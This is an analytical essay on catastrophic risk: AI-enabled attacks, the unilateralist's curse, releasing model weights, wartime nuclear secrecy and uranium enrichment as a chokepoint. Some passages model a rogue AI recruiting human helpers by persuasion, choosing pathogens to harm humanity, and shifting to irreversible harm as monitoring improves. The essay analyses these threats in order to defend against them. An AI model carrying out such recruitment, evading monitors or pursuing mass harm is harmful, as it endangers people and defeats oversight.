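In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reported a real cyberattack carried out by AI from start to finish. They attributed this to AI systems losing track of their progress or failing to recover from simple errors during long sequences of steps. That summer's break-ins showed that AI agents could complete such a sequence against real companies. Software defences can still limit the damage. Hugging Face expelled the intruders within days, and companies can usually restore what they have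 backed up.

### Biology

An attacker has to complete many steps before releasing a pathogen, and novices with AI help did no better at the core laboratory tasks than novices without it. After a release, defenders have to protect billions of people, any of whom could be infected, and they can't do it overnight the way a company can patch its servers.

Bengio thinks biological weapons would be a prime choice for a rogue AI because an attacker can develop them quietly and release them all at once, and the deaths then multiply while defenders look for a cure. He thinks armies have seldom used such weapons mainly because a pathogen can also infect the side that released it. Even a side with a cure could lose its protection if the pathogen mutated. This risk would not deter a rogue AI that wanted to eliminate humanity.

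Having more and better AI systems may not help defenders enough. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an AI system that predicts protein behaviour very well but may still struggle to find cures for toxic agents designed by a somewhat weaker system. In other fields, defenders could rely on having the best models first, but they lose that advantage if the field reaches a ceiling where better models improve performance very little. The ability to defend against misuse then depends on whether the technology itself favours attack or defence.

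A large number of AI systems could still propose many vaccines at once, but extra copies of a model speed up testing and manufacturing much less than design. The well-behaved majority has its greatest advantage before the pathogen is released, when investigators could still catch someone buying materials or growing a culture.

### Persuasion

A rogue AI system that needs a human helper has to persuade only one suitable person. If each person it approaches has a 1% chance of agreeing, it has a 95% chance of recruiting at least one after 300 approaches.

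The people a rogue AI approaches can also report it. If 5% of them did, and a single report ended the campaign, the AI would find a helper before anyone reported it only about one time in six. Defenders therefore need enough people to recognise what is happening and someone to act on the first report, but they do not need to make everyone immune to persuasion.

The weak point in this defence is recognising manipulation. Bengio and colleagues report that labelling content as AI-generated has not proven effective at reducing manipulation. People who know a lot about AI, or use it often, are just as likely to be deceived as others. Developers could monitor a model's outputs for manipulation, but they would first have to define it, and much of good teaching is also an attempt to change somebody's mind. Defenders also could not monitor a rogue system running on somebody else's computers, because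 they would not have access to its outputs.

Swinging an election requires persuading many thousands of people, so successes and failures tend to average out, and a few rogue AI systems have less of an advantage.

### When better detection changes the attack

The calculations so far hold the attacker's method fixed, but an attacker who learns that one kind of attack no longer works can try another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two US Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, models an attacker with a fixed amount of effort. In the model, when defenders get better at detection, the attacker shifts effort towards harm that nobody can intercept or undo.

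A made-up example shows how this could happen. An attacker makes ten attempts a year and chooses whichever method does the most damage on average. An ordinary attack does 10 units of damage, unless monitors catch it, in which case it does none. The other method permanently destroys records, and monitors cannot stop it. It works only one time in five but does 30 units of damage when it works, so it averages 6 per attempt.

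| Share of ordinary attacks that monitors catch | Average damage per ordinary attack | Attacker's choice | Damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | Ordinary | 80 |
| 50% | 5 | Irreversible | 60 |
| 90% | 1 | Irreversible | 60 |

The first improvement in monitoring reduces damage, but not to the 50 a defender would expect, because the attacker switches. All the remaining damage is now permanent, and the next improvement does not reduce it.

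Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention works against irreversible, system-wide harm. This follows from their assumption that no review can intercept the irreversible action. That assumption fits some real acts, such as sending a secret to a million people at once, but many others can be intercepted. Someone planning to release a pathogen has to prepare first, which gives defenders several chances to intervene, and a bank can hold a large transfer until a second person approves it. The model also assumes that attackers' effort is fixed, but an attacker whose usual methods stop working may give up. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee describe fitting the model to real data as the central open problem.

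In their model, companies left to themselves spend too little on prevention when a failure at one can spread to others, because each company pays the full cost of its own precautions while the rest share the benefit. The shortfall grows with how far a failure can spread. Economists have long known this problem from other shared risks. It can arise even when every company and every AI system on the defending side behaves well.

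## When one well-meaning actor decides for everyone

An outlier can be dangerous without being hostile. If many well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone, the one who most underestimates the danger may take it and so decide for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

One of the paper's examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In 1859, a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would provide some hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin meant no harm, but he was more optimistic than the many other people who could have imported rabbits and had not.

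### The most optimistic estimate decides

In the model, several actors consider the same act, which has a true value V for the world. Each wants to act only if V is positive, but none knows V. Each makes an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The errors are independent, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

Suppose the act is harmful, with V = −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

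1. An actor goes ahead only if its error is above +1, which happens 16% of the time.
2. It therefore holds back 84% of the time, and ten actors all hold back with probability 0.84^10, or about 18%.
3. The chance that at least one of the ten goes ahead is about 82%.

With four actors the chance is about 50%, and with a hundred it is almost 100%. Yet the group as a whole has good information, since the average of the ten estimates would be positive less than once in a thousand times. The harm comes from letting the actor with the highest estimate decide, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overvalued the prize.

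In the model, plainly terrible acts are less likely to go ahead. If V is −2, a single actor errs only 2.3% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten goes ahead is 21%. But this assumes that actors judge terrible acts as accurately as mild ones. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, expects judgements about rare disasters to be less accurate, because there is little data and people's estimates depend on whichever theory they favour. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles from 1 to 2, an act with V = −2 is as likely to happen as the milder act was with the smaller errors.

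Real people behave only partly like the actors in the model. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments, some with policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. Participants often imposed an event on everyone when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes held them back. The tendency to act was usually stronger, but the dislike of sole responsibility reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

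### Three remedies and what they cost

Actors can try to prevent this by sharing what they know before anyone acts, but they may not know who the others are, and well-informed people can still disagree after a long discussion. Sometimes the discussion itself is dangerous, for instance when the question is whether to reveal how to make a weapon.

Actors who cannot talk to each other can still allow for the bias in their own position. An actor's choice matters only if everyone else has held back, which suggests that the others thought the act harmful. An actor should therefore go ahead only if it estimates the act's value to be well above zero. In an example where good and bad acts are equally common, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. If four actors raise their threshold from 0 to 1, the chance that one of them commits the harmful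 act falls from 50% to 9%. The chance that an act truly worth +1 happens also falls, from almost 100% to 94%.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a LessWrong essay, points out that if everyone holds back out of caution, nobody can treat the others' inaction as evidence about the act. Instead, each person who thinks the act is good should act only some of the time. Suppose 15 people can each publish a paper, each judges it correctly 75% of the time, and all consider publishing a harmful paper as bad as withholding a good one. Each person who favors publishing should then do so with a probability of about 15%. A harmful paper would still come out about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone simply followed their own judgement. A majority vote would get it wrong only about 2% of the time.

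The remaining remedy is to let the group decide, by a vote or through an existing law or institution. Members who disagree can keep their opinions but must follow the decision, or as Bostrom and colleagues put it, "comply in action, defy in thought". This table applies three rules to the ten actors from the first example.

| Rule for ten actors | Chance that a harmful act (V = −1) happens | Chance that a good act (V = +1) happens |
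|---|---|---|
| Any one can act alone | 82% | Almost 100% |
| At least six must approve | 0.2% | 99% |
| All ten must approve | Almost 0% | 18% |

Voting looks far better than the alternatives, but somebody has to organise the vote and decide who takes part. If only those able to act can vote, the electorate leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the act was wrong, as well as everyone else who would have to live with the result. Voting also works only if the losers accept the outcome. In 1939, Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his results on nuclear fission, and that was enough to undermine other physicists' attempt at secrecy.

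### When one actor can block a good act

The last row of the table shows the opposite of the curse, when every actor has a veto. The most pessimistic estimate then decides, and an act worth +1 is blocked 82% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues mention the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block most resolutions, although many vetoes reflect national interests rather than mistakes about the common good.

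People who hold information can block others' work by withholding it. In 2013, researchers reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they left out the genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that this may have increased the risk by severely limiting who could work on a treatment. Other laboratories later tested the microbe and found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin.

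A veto is still the right rule when wrongly approving an action would be much worse than wrongly blocking it, as it would have been aboard Vasili Arkhipov's submarine in 1962.

### Horsepox by mail order

In 2016, the virologist David Evans and his team at the University of Alberta built a horsepox virus from pieces of DNA they had ordered by mail. Horsepox does not cause disease in people and may no longer exist in nature. However, the same method could produce its close relative variola, the virus that causes smallpox. Smallpox killed about 30% of the people it infected before a global campaign eradicated it. Tonix, an American drug company, funded the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine.

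In *Horsepox synthesis* (2018), the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis asked whether the synthesis of horsepox virus was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He imagined 100 scientists who each decide, impartially and in good faith, whether making the virus would be good for humanity. The virus is made unless all 100 decide against it. Lentzos (2018), in *How do we control dangerous biological research?*, quotes this passage and says the experiment exposed three gaps in the American rules on dual-use research. Horsepox was not on the list of microbes that required a review, the rules applied only to research with US government funding, and they did not call for a collective decision.

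A committee at the publisher PLOS reviewed the paper and concluded that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks. Two leading journals had already rejected it. Whatever their reasons, a researcher needs only one journal to accept a paper, so the decision to publish can suffer from the same curse as the decision to do the experiment.

Noyce and Evans defend the work in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018). They say they told the World Health Organization about their plans, obtained every approval their university required, commissioned a legal review, and had four Canadian federal agencies evaluate the paper. They argue that skilled scientists could already have worked out the method from earlier publications, and that anyone else would lack the training, inside knowledge and equipment to use it. They think governments should regulate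 dangerous products rather than methods. Canada already makes it a crime to possess variola.

Other experts disagree about both the benefit and the risk. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, finds that the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine is weak and the business case even weaker. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall support the researchers on the risk, concluding in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that such experiments would remain technically challenging even after publication. By contrast, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* says that many molecular biologists could carry out the protocol. Noyce and Evans say that DNA companies screen orders well, but *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) warns that most firms fall outside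 the screening system.

The horsepox case fits the model only in part. Evans's team consulted far more people than a lone optimist would, but those consultations did not amount to a collective decision on whether anyone should do the experiment. Nobody knows how many other teams considered making the virus and held back. Tonix also stood to make money, while the model assumes that everyone acts for the common good. The case clearly shows that one team can decide such a question for everyone, but it does not show that the team decided wrongly, since Noyce and Evans themselves call the risk unquantifiable.

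Criticism of the project did not stop others like it. In January 2020, Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020) observed in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that hardly anyone seemed to notice.

### Releasing a model's weights

An AI company faces a similar decision when it considers publishing the weights of a capable model. While the model runs only on the company's computers, the company can correct a mistake by adding filters, suspending a user or withdrawing the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy and retrain it, for example to remove its refusals. The company can't recall those copies, even if it takes down the download page.

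Irreversibility makes the curse worse. If an act is reversible, the other actors can at least try to undo it, though this takes effort and some harm may occur first. After one company has published its model's weights, the others cannot undo the release by showing restraint.

Suppose ten companies each have an AI system that is unusually good at biology. Publishing one would help medical researchers and let outsiders look for flaws, but it would also help anyone trying to make a pathogen. If the true value of publishing is −1, the model gives an 82% chance that at least one well-meaning company publishes. The chance grows over time, because companies that hold back can still publish later and publication can't be undone. If each company decided afresh and independently every year, the chance would reach 99% after three years. In practice, the increase would be smaller, because a company's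 later judgements would resemble its earlier ones and better evidence might reduce its errors.

The harm also depends on what is already public. The first release of a model with a new dangerous ability matters most, and a tenth similar release adds little. This gives each company a reason to publish if it thinks a rival is about to, because holding back would then prevent little harm. If every company reasons this way, one of them will publish even if they would all have preferred that nobody did.

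A national law could take the decision about release away from companies, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that this can recreate the problem between countries. The country that judges release most favourably is then the most likely to allow it.

### Institutions and shared errors

Armstrong accepts the model but thinks that existing institutions often limit the curse. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch them. A single city might be able to afford to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, but it seems very unlikely to do so over the rest of the world's objections. He considers the curse most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and writes that future AI falls into all three.

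The numbers also hold only if the actors' errors are independent. Ten companies may hire from the same universities, read the same papers and run the same safety tests, so they may all make the same mistakes. The next table again uses the harmful act with a value of −1.

| Errors of the ten actors | Chance that at least one would act alone | Chance that at least six approve |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 82% | 0.2% |
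| Half of the variance is shared | 54% | 8% |
| Identical | 16% | 16% |

Shared errors weaken the curse, because ten actors who think alike are less likely to include an unusual optimist. But they also weaken the main remedy, since a vote is no safer than one person's judgement if all ten make the same mistake.

### When the lone actor is right

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online essay, argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to the threat of prison, and that a rule of deferring to the group would slow progress. It cites the slave rescuer Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. The essay concedes that sharing weapons technology calls for caution, but considers well-meaning individuals a minor factor in that area. The horsepox dispute is some evidence against that, since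 critics were concerned about a method published by researchers who were trying to make a vaccine.

Another of the essay's examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. Unlike a decision to publish a virus or a model's weights, his judgement made an irreversible act less likely, so his case supports a right to refuse more than a right to go ahead alone.

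Whistleblowing is a harder case for the principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of American involvement in Vietnam, and could not take them back. Most people with access presumably opposed a leak, so he would have lost a vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted to know. They also suspect that people are more likely to remember lone actors who turned out to be right than those who did harm.

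Including outsiders helps in Ellsberg's case because the people with access were government staff, and the public had a strong interest in what they were hiding. But Ellsberg could not have asked the public without revealing that the papers existed. A potential whistleblower can only guess how such a vote would go, and someone convinced of being right may well guess wrong. A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights has less excuse for guessing, because it can usually describe the model's abilities to outsiders and ask for their judgement first.

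## How nuclear physicists used secrecy and public warning

Frédéric Joliot-Curie's decision to publish in 1939 is the best-known failure of restraint in nuclear physics, but physicists tried many ways to keep the bomb from a dangerous government. They filed a secret patent, censored their own journals and petitioned a president, and one left the Manhattan Project. Few of these efforts stopped someone who disagreed from going ahead alone.

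### Szilard's secret patent

In London in 1933, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany when Hitler took power, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If one neutron could make an atomic nucleus release two neutrons, those two could make two more nuclei release four, and so on. After 80 doublings, about 1.2 × 10^24 nuclei would be reacting, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

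Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. He warned officials of a small but real chance of making bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones, the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). But a secret patent could not stop scientists abroad from having the same idea. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau also had it in 1934, the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022).

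Szilard may not have intended the patent to stop anyone. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian, says Szilard hoped it would persuade British officials to fund research. Grace leaves his purpose open in her long study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. According to MIRI's summary of the study, *New report* (2015), the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. British scientists had good reason not to be interested, since the patent assumed a nuclear process that nobody had yet observed.

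### The appeal to the French

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered such a process, fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists to keep further results secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

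On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might have to withhold their results, and promised to cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable. In mid-March, Joliot-Curie's team published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

Szilard and Fermi had just found the same thing. German troops had invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, argued for holding back the Columbia papers. Fermi disagreed but said he would follow the majority. When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to protect. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

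On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Because scientists feared losing credit, they would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts. The editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers, also agreed.

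Joliot-Curie refused in early April. He believed in open science, and his team needed the credit for its discoveries to raise money for research on nuclear power, which it expected to achieve long before a bomb. The French also doubted that every laboratory would comply with a plan that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A mistaken news report had led them to think Americans had already published the main result. Weart suggests they might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

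On 22 April, the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The Columbia group had given up on secrecy too. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

The episode resembles the unilateralist's curse, although Joliot-Curie was influenced by distrust of the other laboratories as well as by optimism about the research. Any laboratory that kept its results secret also risked losing credit to one that published.

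Historians and researchers differ on how much harm the refusal did. MIRI says that the French publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes, whereas Weart describes nuclear energy research programmes. The speed of the German response suggests that the paper triggered it. But Ord writes that once news of fission spread, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week, so silence would more likely have delayed the German programme than prevented it.

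### American censorship from 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was still neutral, and fission papers kept appearing in its journals. Szilard hoped that a new federal committee on uranium would impose secrecy, but at a meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

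Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own paper on reactor design, and he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold a doctoral thesis. He knew that withholding work put young physicists at a disadvantage and proposed extra pay to compensate them.

In May, Louis Turner of Princeton University sent him a paper on uranium-238, the common form of uranium. Turner had worked out that a reactor should turn it into a new element that could also undergo fission. That element was plutonium, which offered an easier route to a bomb because chemists could separate it from uranium. Turner agreed to delay publication.

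On 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson that described the first step of the same process. The two men had not realized that their work was relevant to fission, and they were not defying the other physicists. A voluntary system could therefore fail even if nobody opposed it.

The paper brought protests from as far away as Britain, which helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had been trying to organise a review system. He asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee under the National Academy of Sciences. The committee would circulate sensitive papers among a few researchers and publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks, it controlled what American journals printed on fission, without government involvement. Physicists at the University of California discovered plutonium that winter,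 and the details stayed out of print until after the war, as Bernstein notes in *Secrets*.

Breit's system restrained dissenters more effectively than Szilard's telegrams had, because an author who disagreed could no longer get a fission paper into a leading American journal. It also came at a better time, as France was falling to Germany. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. But the committee could not stop anyone abroad from making the same discoveries. Ord reports that German physicists worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb in July 1940.

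### The graphite measurement

The most important result that physicists withheld may have been about graphite. Many reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they are more likely to split uranium, but absorbs very few of them. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Anderson found that carbon, the element in graphite, absorbs few enough neutrons to be used this way. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but he agreed after George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked him to do the same.

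In January 1941, Walther Bothe tested German graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Germany gave up on graphite as a moderator and relied on heavy water from Norway, but Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted the supply. *Piles of piles* (2020) treats Bothe's result as an error with profound consequences. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure for graphite could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

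Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue instead that Bothe was right about the graphite he had. He measured the diffusion length L, which indicates how far neutrons travel through a material before it absorbs them, and calculated absorption from

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²).

Here σₐ and σₛ are cross-sections, each atom's effective target areas for absorbing and scattering neutrons, and N is the number of atoms per unit volume. A longer diffusion length means less absorption. American and German scientists both used a value of σₛ that was nearly a fifth too low, so they overestimated absorption. The corrected estimates still show that the German graphite absorbed more neutrons than the American kinds.

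| Material | Absorption cross-section (millibarns) | Impurities, expressed as parts of boron per million |
|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | None |
| Best American graphite | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary American graphite | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| German graphite | 7.7 | 6.6 |

A boron atom absorbs neutrons about 240,000 times as readily as a carbon atom, so even a few parts per million of boron matter a great deal. The Americans had an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while German manufacturers had lost their American imports by January 1940. EPJ H's *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program* (2025) adds that tests in January 1941 discouraged Fermi as well as Bothe. American researchers found the purer coke later that year.

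Publishing Fermi's figure would have shown the Germans that impurities were the problem and that pure carbon would work. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected boron in the graphite only months after Bothe's test, although Bothe apparently never learned of this directly. To use this knowledge, Germany would have needed pure graphite in bulk. A Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that his company could have supplied a small quantity in 1940, but the American programme used about 2,000 tonnes. Soviet scientists also published an accurate measurement in the *Physical Review* in 1940, but Ord writes that the Germans do not appear to have noticed.

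Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average across the ways events might have gone, but that they may actually have made little difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. MIRI notes that nobody has independently vetted Grace's conclusions.

### What the silence revealed

In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through American journals for responses to a discovery about uranium that he had helped make. He found nothing on fission and noticed that the leading researchers had stopped publishing. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a Soviet project. Ord doubts that the United States had any realistic way to prevent this inference. Flerov's letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had already obtained a summary of Britain's main report on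 the bomb in September 1941.

In August 1945, the US government published the Smyth Report, an account of the atomic bomb project that was meant to separate what its workers could discuss from what they could not. A sentence in the first version mentioned reactor poisoning, in which by-products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials removed that sentence from the second version, but Soviet readers compared the two line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

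The most valuable information may have been that a bomb was possible at all. After Hiroshima, governments knew that enough effort would succeed, so they no longer had to risk enormous sums on a weapon that might never work. That autumn, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, nine young physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the bomb worked and publish the details.

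### Spies inside the project

Censoring journals did not stop insiders from secretly passing on documents. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist, joined the British bomb programme in 1941 and gave its secrets to the Soviet Union. In August 1944 he went to Los Alamos, the main American weapons laboratory, and he later supplied detailed designs of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, passed on a description of the bomb, and David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied details of its explosive parts.

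About half a million people worked on the American project at some point, so it was likely to include some spies even if very few people were willing to spy. Most workers knew little of value, but one well-placed physicist could give away secrets that thousands of others had kept.

Officials also did not reliably recognise who was dangerous. In August 1940, US military intelligence advised against employing Fermi or Szilard on secret work, calling Fermi "undoubtedly a Fascist" and Szilard "very pro-German". The New York Review of Books points out that Fermi was not a fascist and that Szilard was terrified of the Germans. Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, later received clearance.

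By 1944, the head of the Soviet programme had about 3,000 pages of recent intelligence to review. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough, and cites common estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Much of the American lead therefore came from things that spies could not steal, such as uranium and factories.

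Ord warns that the Soviet success may have depended on unusual conditions, including a large spy network and widespread sympathy for communism, but he guesses that spying will remain effective. He concludes that AI developers should not plan to build powerful systems first and work on safety afterwards, because rivals could be close behind by then.

The Soviet Union was then an American ally, and its recruiters appealed to the good of the world more often than they offered money. Some of the spies may therefore have been well-meaning unilateralists. In 1944, Bohr tried to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to bring in the Soviet Union as a partner before anyone used the bomb, hoping to avoid an arms race. Churchill refused. The spies gave away the information without permission, and because they did so secretly, their leaks could not build the trust Bohr wanted.

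Secrecy also left the project's scientists to judge on their own a danger that everyone shared. In 1942, Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues' calculations convinced him that it would not, but no outsider could check them. The calculations were right, but American scientists did make mistakes about their bombs. Before a test in 1954, they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing to the explosion, which was three times as powerful as they had predicted.

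### The warning that helped start a race

Szilard also tried to restrain Germany by warning its potential enemies. The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* describes how he drafted a letter in 1939 for Albert Einstein to sign, warning President Roosevelt about German research on nuclear weapons and urging an American response.

This letter led to a small committee that paid for experiments. Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have come any later without the letter, and he disagrees with the common popular account that it started the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. He places the turning point in 1941, when British scientists reported that the United States could build a bomb. The head of the American committee did not pass their report on, so a visitor from Britain persuaded other leading scientists directly.

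This makes Einstein's letter less important, but the British effort also began with scientists who feared Germany. In 1940, the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told the British government that no shelter would protect people from a German bomb and that the best reply would be a threat to use a similar one. They wanted to protect the world from a rogue state, and their warning helped start the programme that produced the weapon.

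Their fear was reasonable given what they knew. Germany had begun official research early and had the industrial capacity, since it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. But in 1942 the German authorities decided against a full-scale bomb programme, and the Allies did surprisingly little spying to find out whether Germany had one. Germany had surrendered by the time the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Einstein said after the war that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing."

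Racing to build a bomb protected the Allies against Germany being the only country to have one, but it also produced knowledge that Soviet spies could steal. Ord concludes that the scientists' technical work did much to speed up Soviet weapons development and bring on the Cold War.

### Dissent inside the project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. He is usually regarded as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. Thousands of other scientists remained, and the work continued.

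Others stayed and tried to influence what would happen after the war. Byers (2002) writes in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that as the German threat faded, many of the project's scientists began to fear what would follow. In November 1944, a Chicago committee led by the industrial metallurgist Zay Jeffries warned in the Jeffries Report that the United States could not count on keeping its lead. The committee called for an international authority to control nuclear energy, and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report developed this idea into a plan in 1946.

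In June 1945, seven Chicago scientists, including Szilard, signed a report by a committee chaired by the physicist James Franck. The Franck Report argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years and that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race more likely. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many countries in a desert or on a barren island.

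The government asked four of the project's leading scientists, among them Fermi and Oppenheimer, to look for a demonstration that might make Japan surrender. They reluctantly concluded that none would work. On 17 July, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition to President Truman, which he never saw. They asked him to consider the danger of an arms race, and not to use the bomb unless Japan had received full surrender terms and refused them.

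These scientists could advise the government but could not block its decisions. Years earlier, Roosevelt had given control of nuclear policy to a small political committee, and his science adviser Vannevar Bush had told the project's scientists not to discuss it. Ord considers this a mistake because some of the best thinking about the weapon's consequences came from scientists. They now hoped to restrain their own government, which controlled the bombs.

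### Pugwash

Rotblat spent much of the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons. In July 1955, he was one of 11 signatories to a manifesto by the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Einstein, who had signed it shortly before he died. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet. They first met in 1957 in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village that gave its name to a long series of conferences.

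At Pugwash, scientists did not have to represent their governments, so they could discuss proposals that diplomats were not ready to make. Many participants also advised their governments. Historians generally credit the conferences with keeping Soviet and Western scientists in contact when official relations were poor, and with contributing to the 1963 partial ban on nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Rotblat and the Pugwash organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

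Pugwash's effect on these treaties is harder to establish. Governments were negotiating at the same time and had their own reasons to agree, including public anger about radioactive fallout and the fright of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Soviet scientists needed official permission to attend, so their willingness to discuss an idea may have reflected a policy change that had already begun. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide kept rising until the mid-1980s. Pugwash could help two governments reach an agreement that both were prepared to consider, but it could not restrain a government that was determined to go ahead.

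## How nuclear materials and weapons were kept from rogue actors

Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to produce. Withholding uranium can therefore work even against people who refuse to cooperate, whereas physicists who wanted to keep a discovery secret needed the cooperation of everyone else who might make it. Since 1945, governments have built most of their controls around these two materials, and others around the people who handle finished weapons.

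### Why the material is a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a scarce input that governments can control to limit access to a technology. Only about one in 140 atoms in natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which cannot. The two are almost identical chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by just over 1%. To get plutonium, a country needs a reactor to make it and a heavily shielded plant to extract it from the radioactive used fuel.

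*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an American government study from 1946, described the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as "huge and bulky in the extreme" but said that future plants might not be. Gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that came into use later, take far less space and electricity. Roughly 5,000 early models running for a year could enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb. Iran built a plant for about 3,000 centrifuges inside a mountain.

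Another weakness is that civilian and military enrichment plants do the same work. The next table uses the standard measure of enrichment effort and assumes that the plant's waste contains 0.3% uranium-235.

| Uranium-235 content | Atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235 | Share of the work needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 140 | 0% |
| 3.67% (power station fuel) | 26 | 59% |
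| 20% (fuel for some research reactors) | 4 | 89% |
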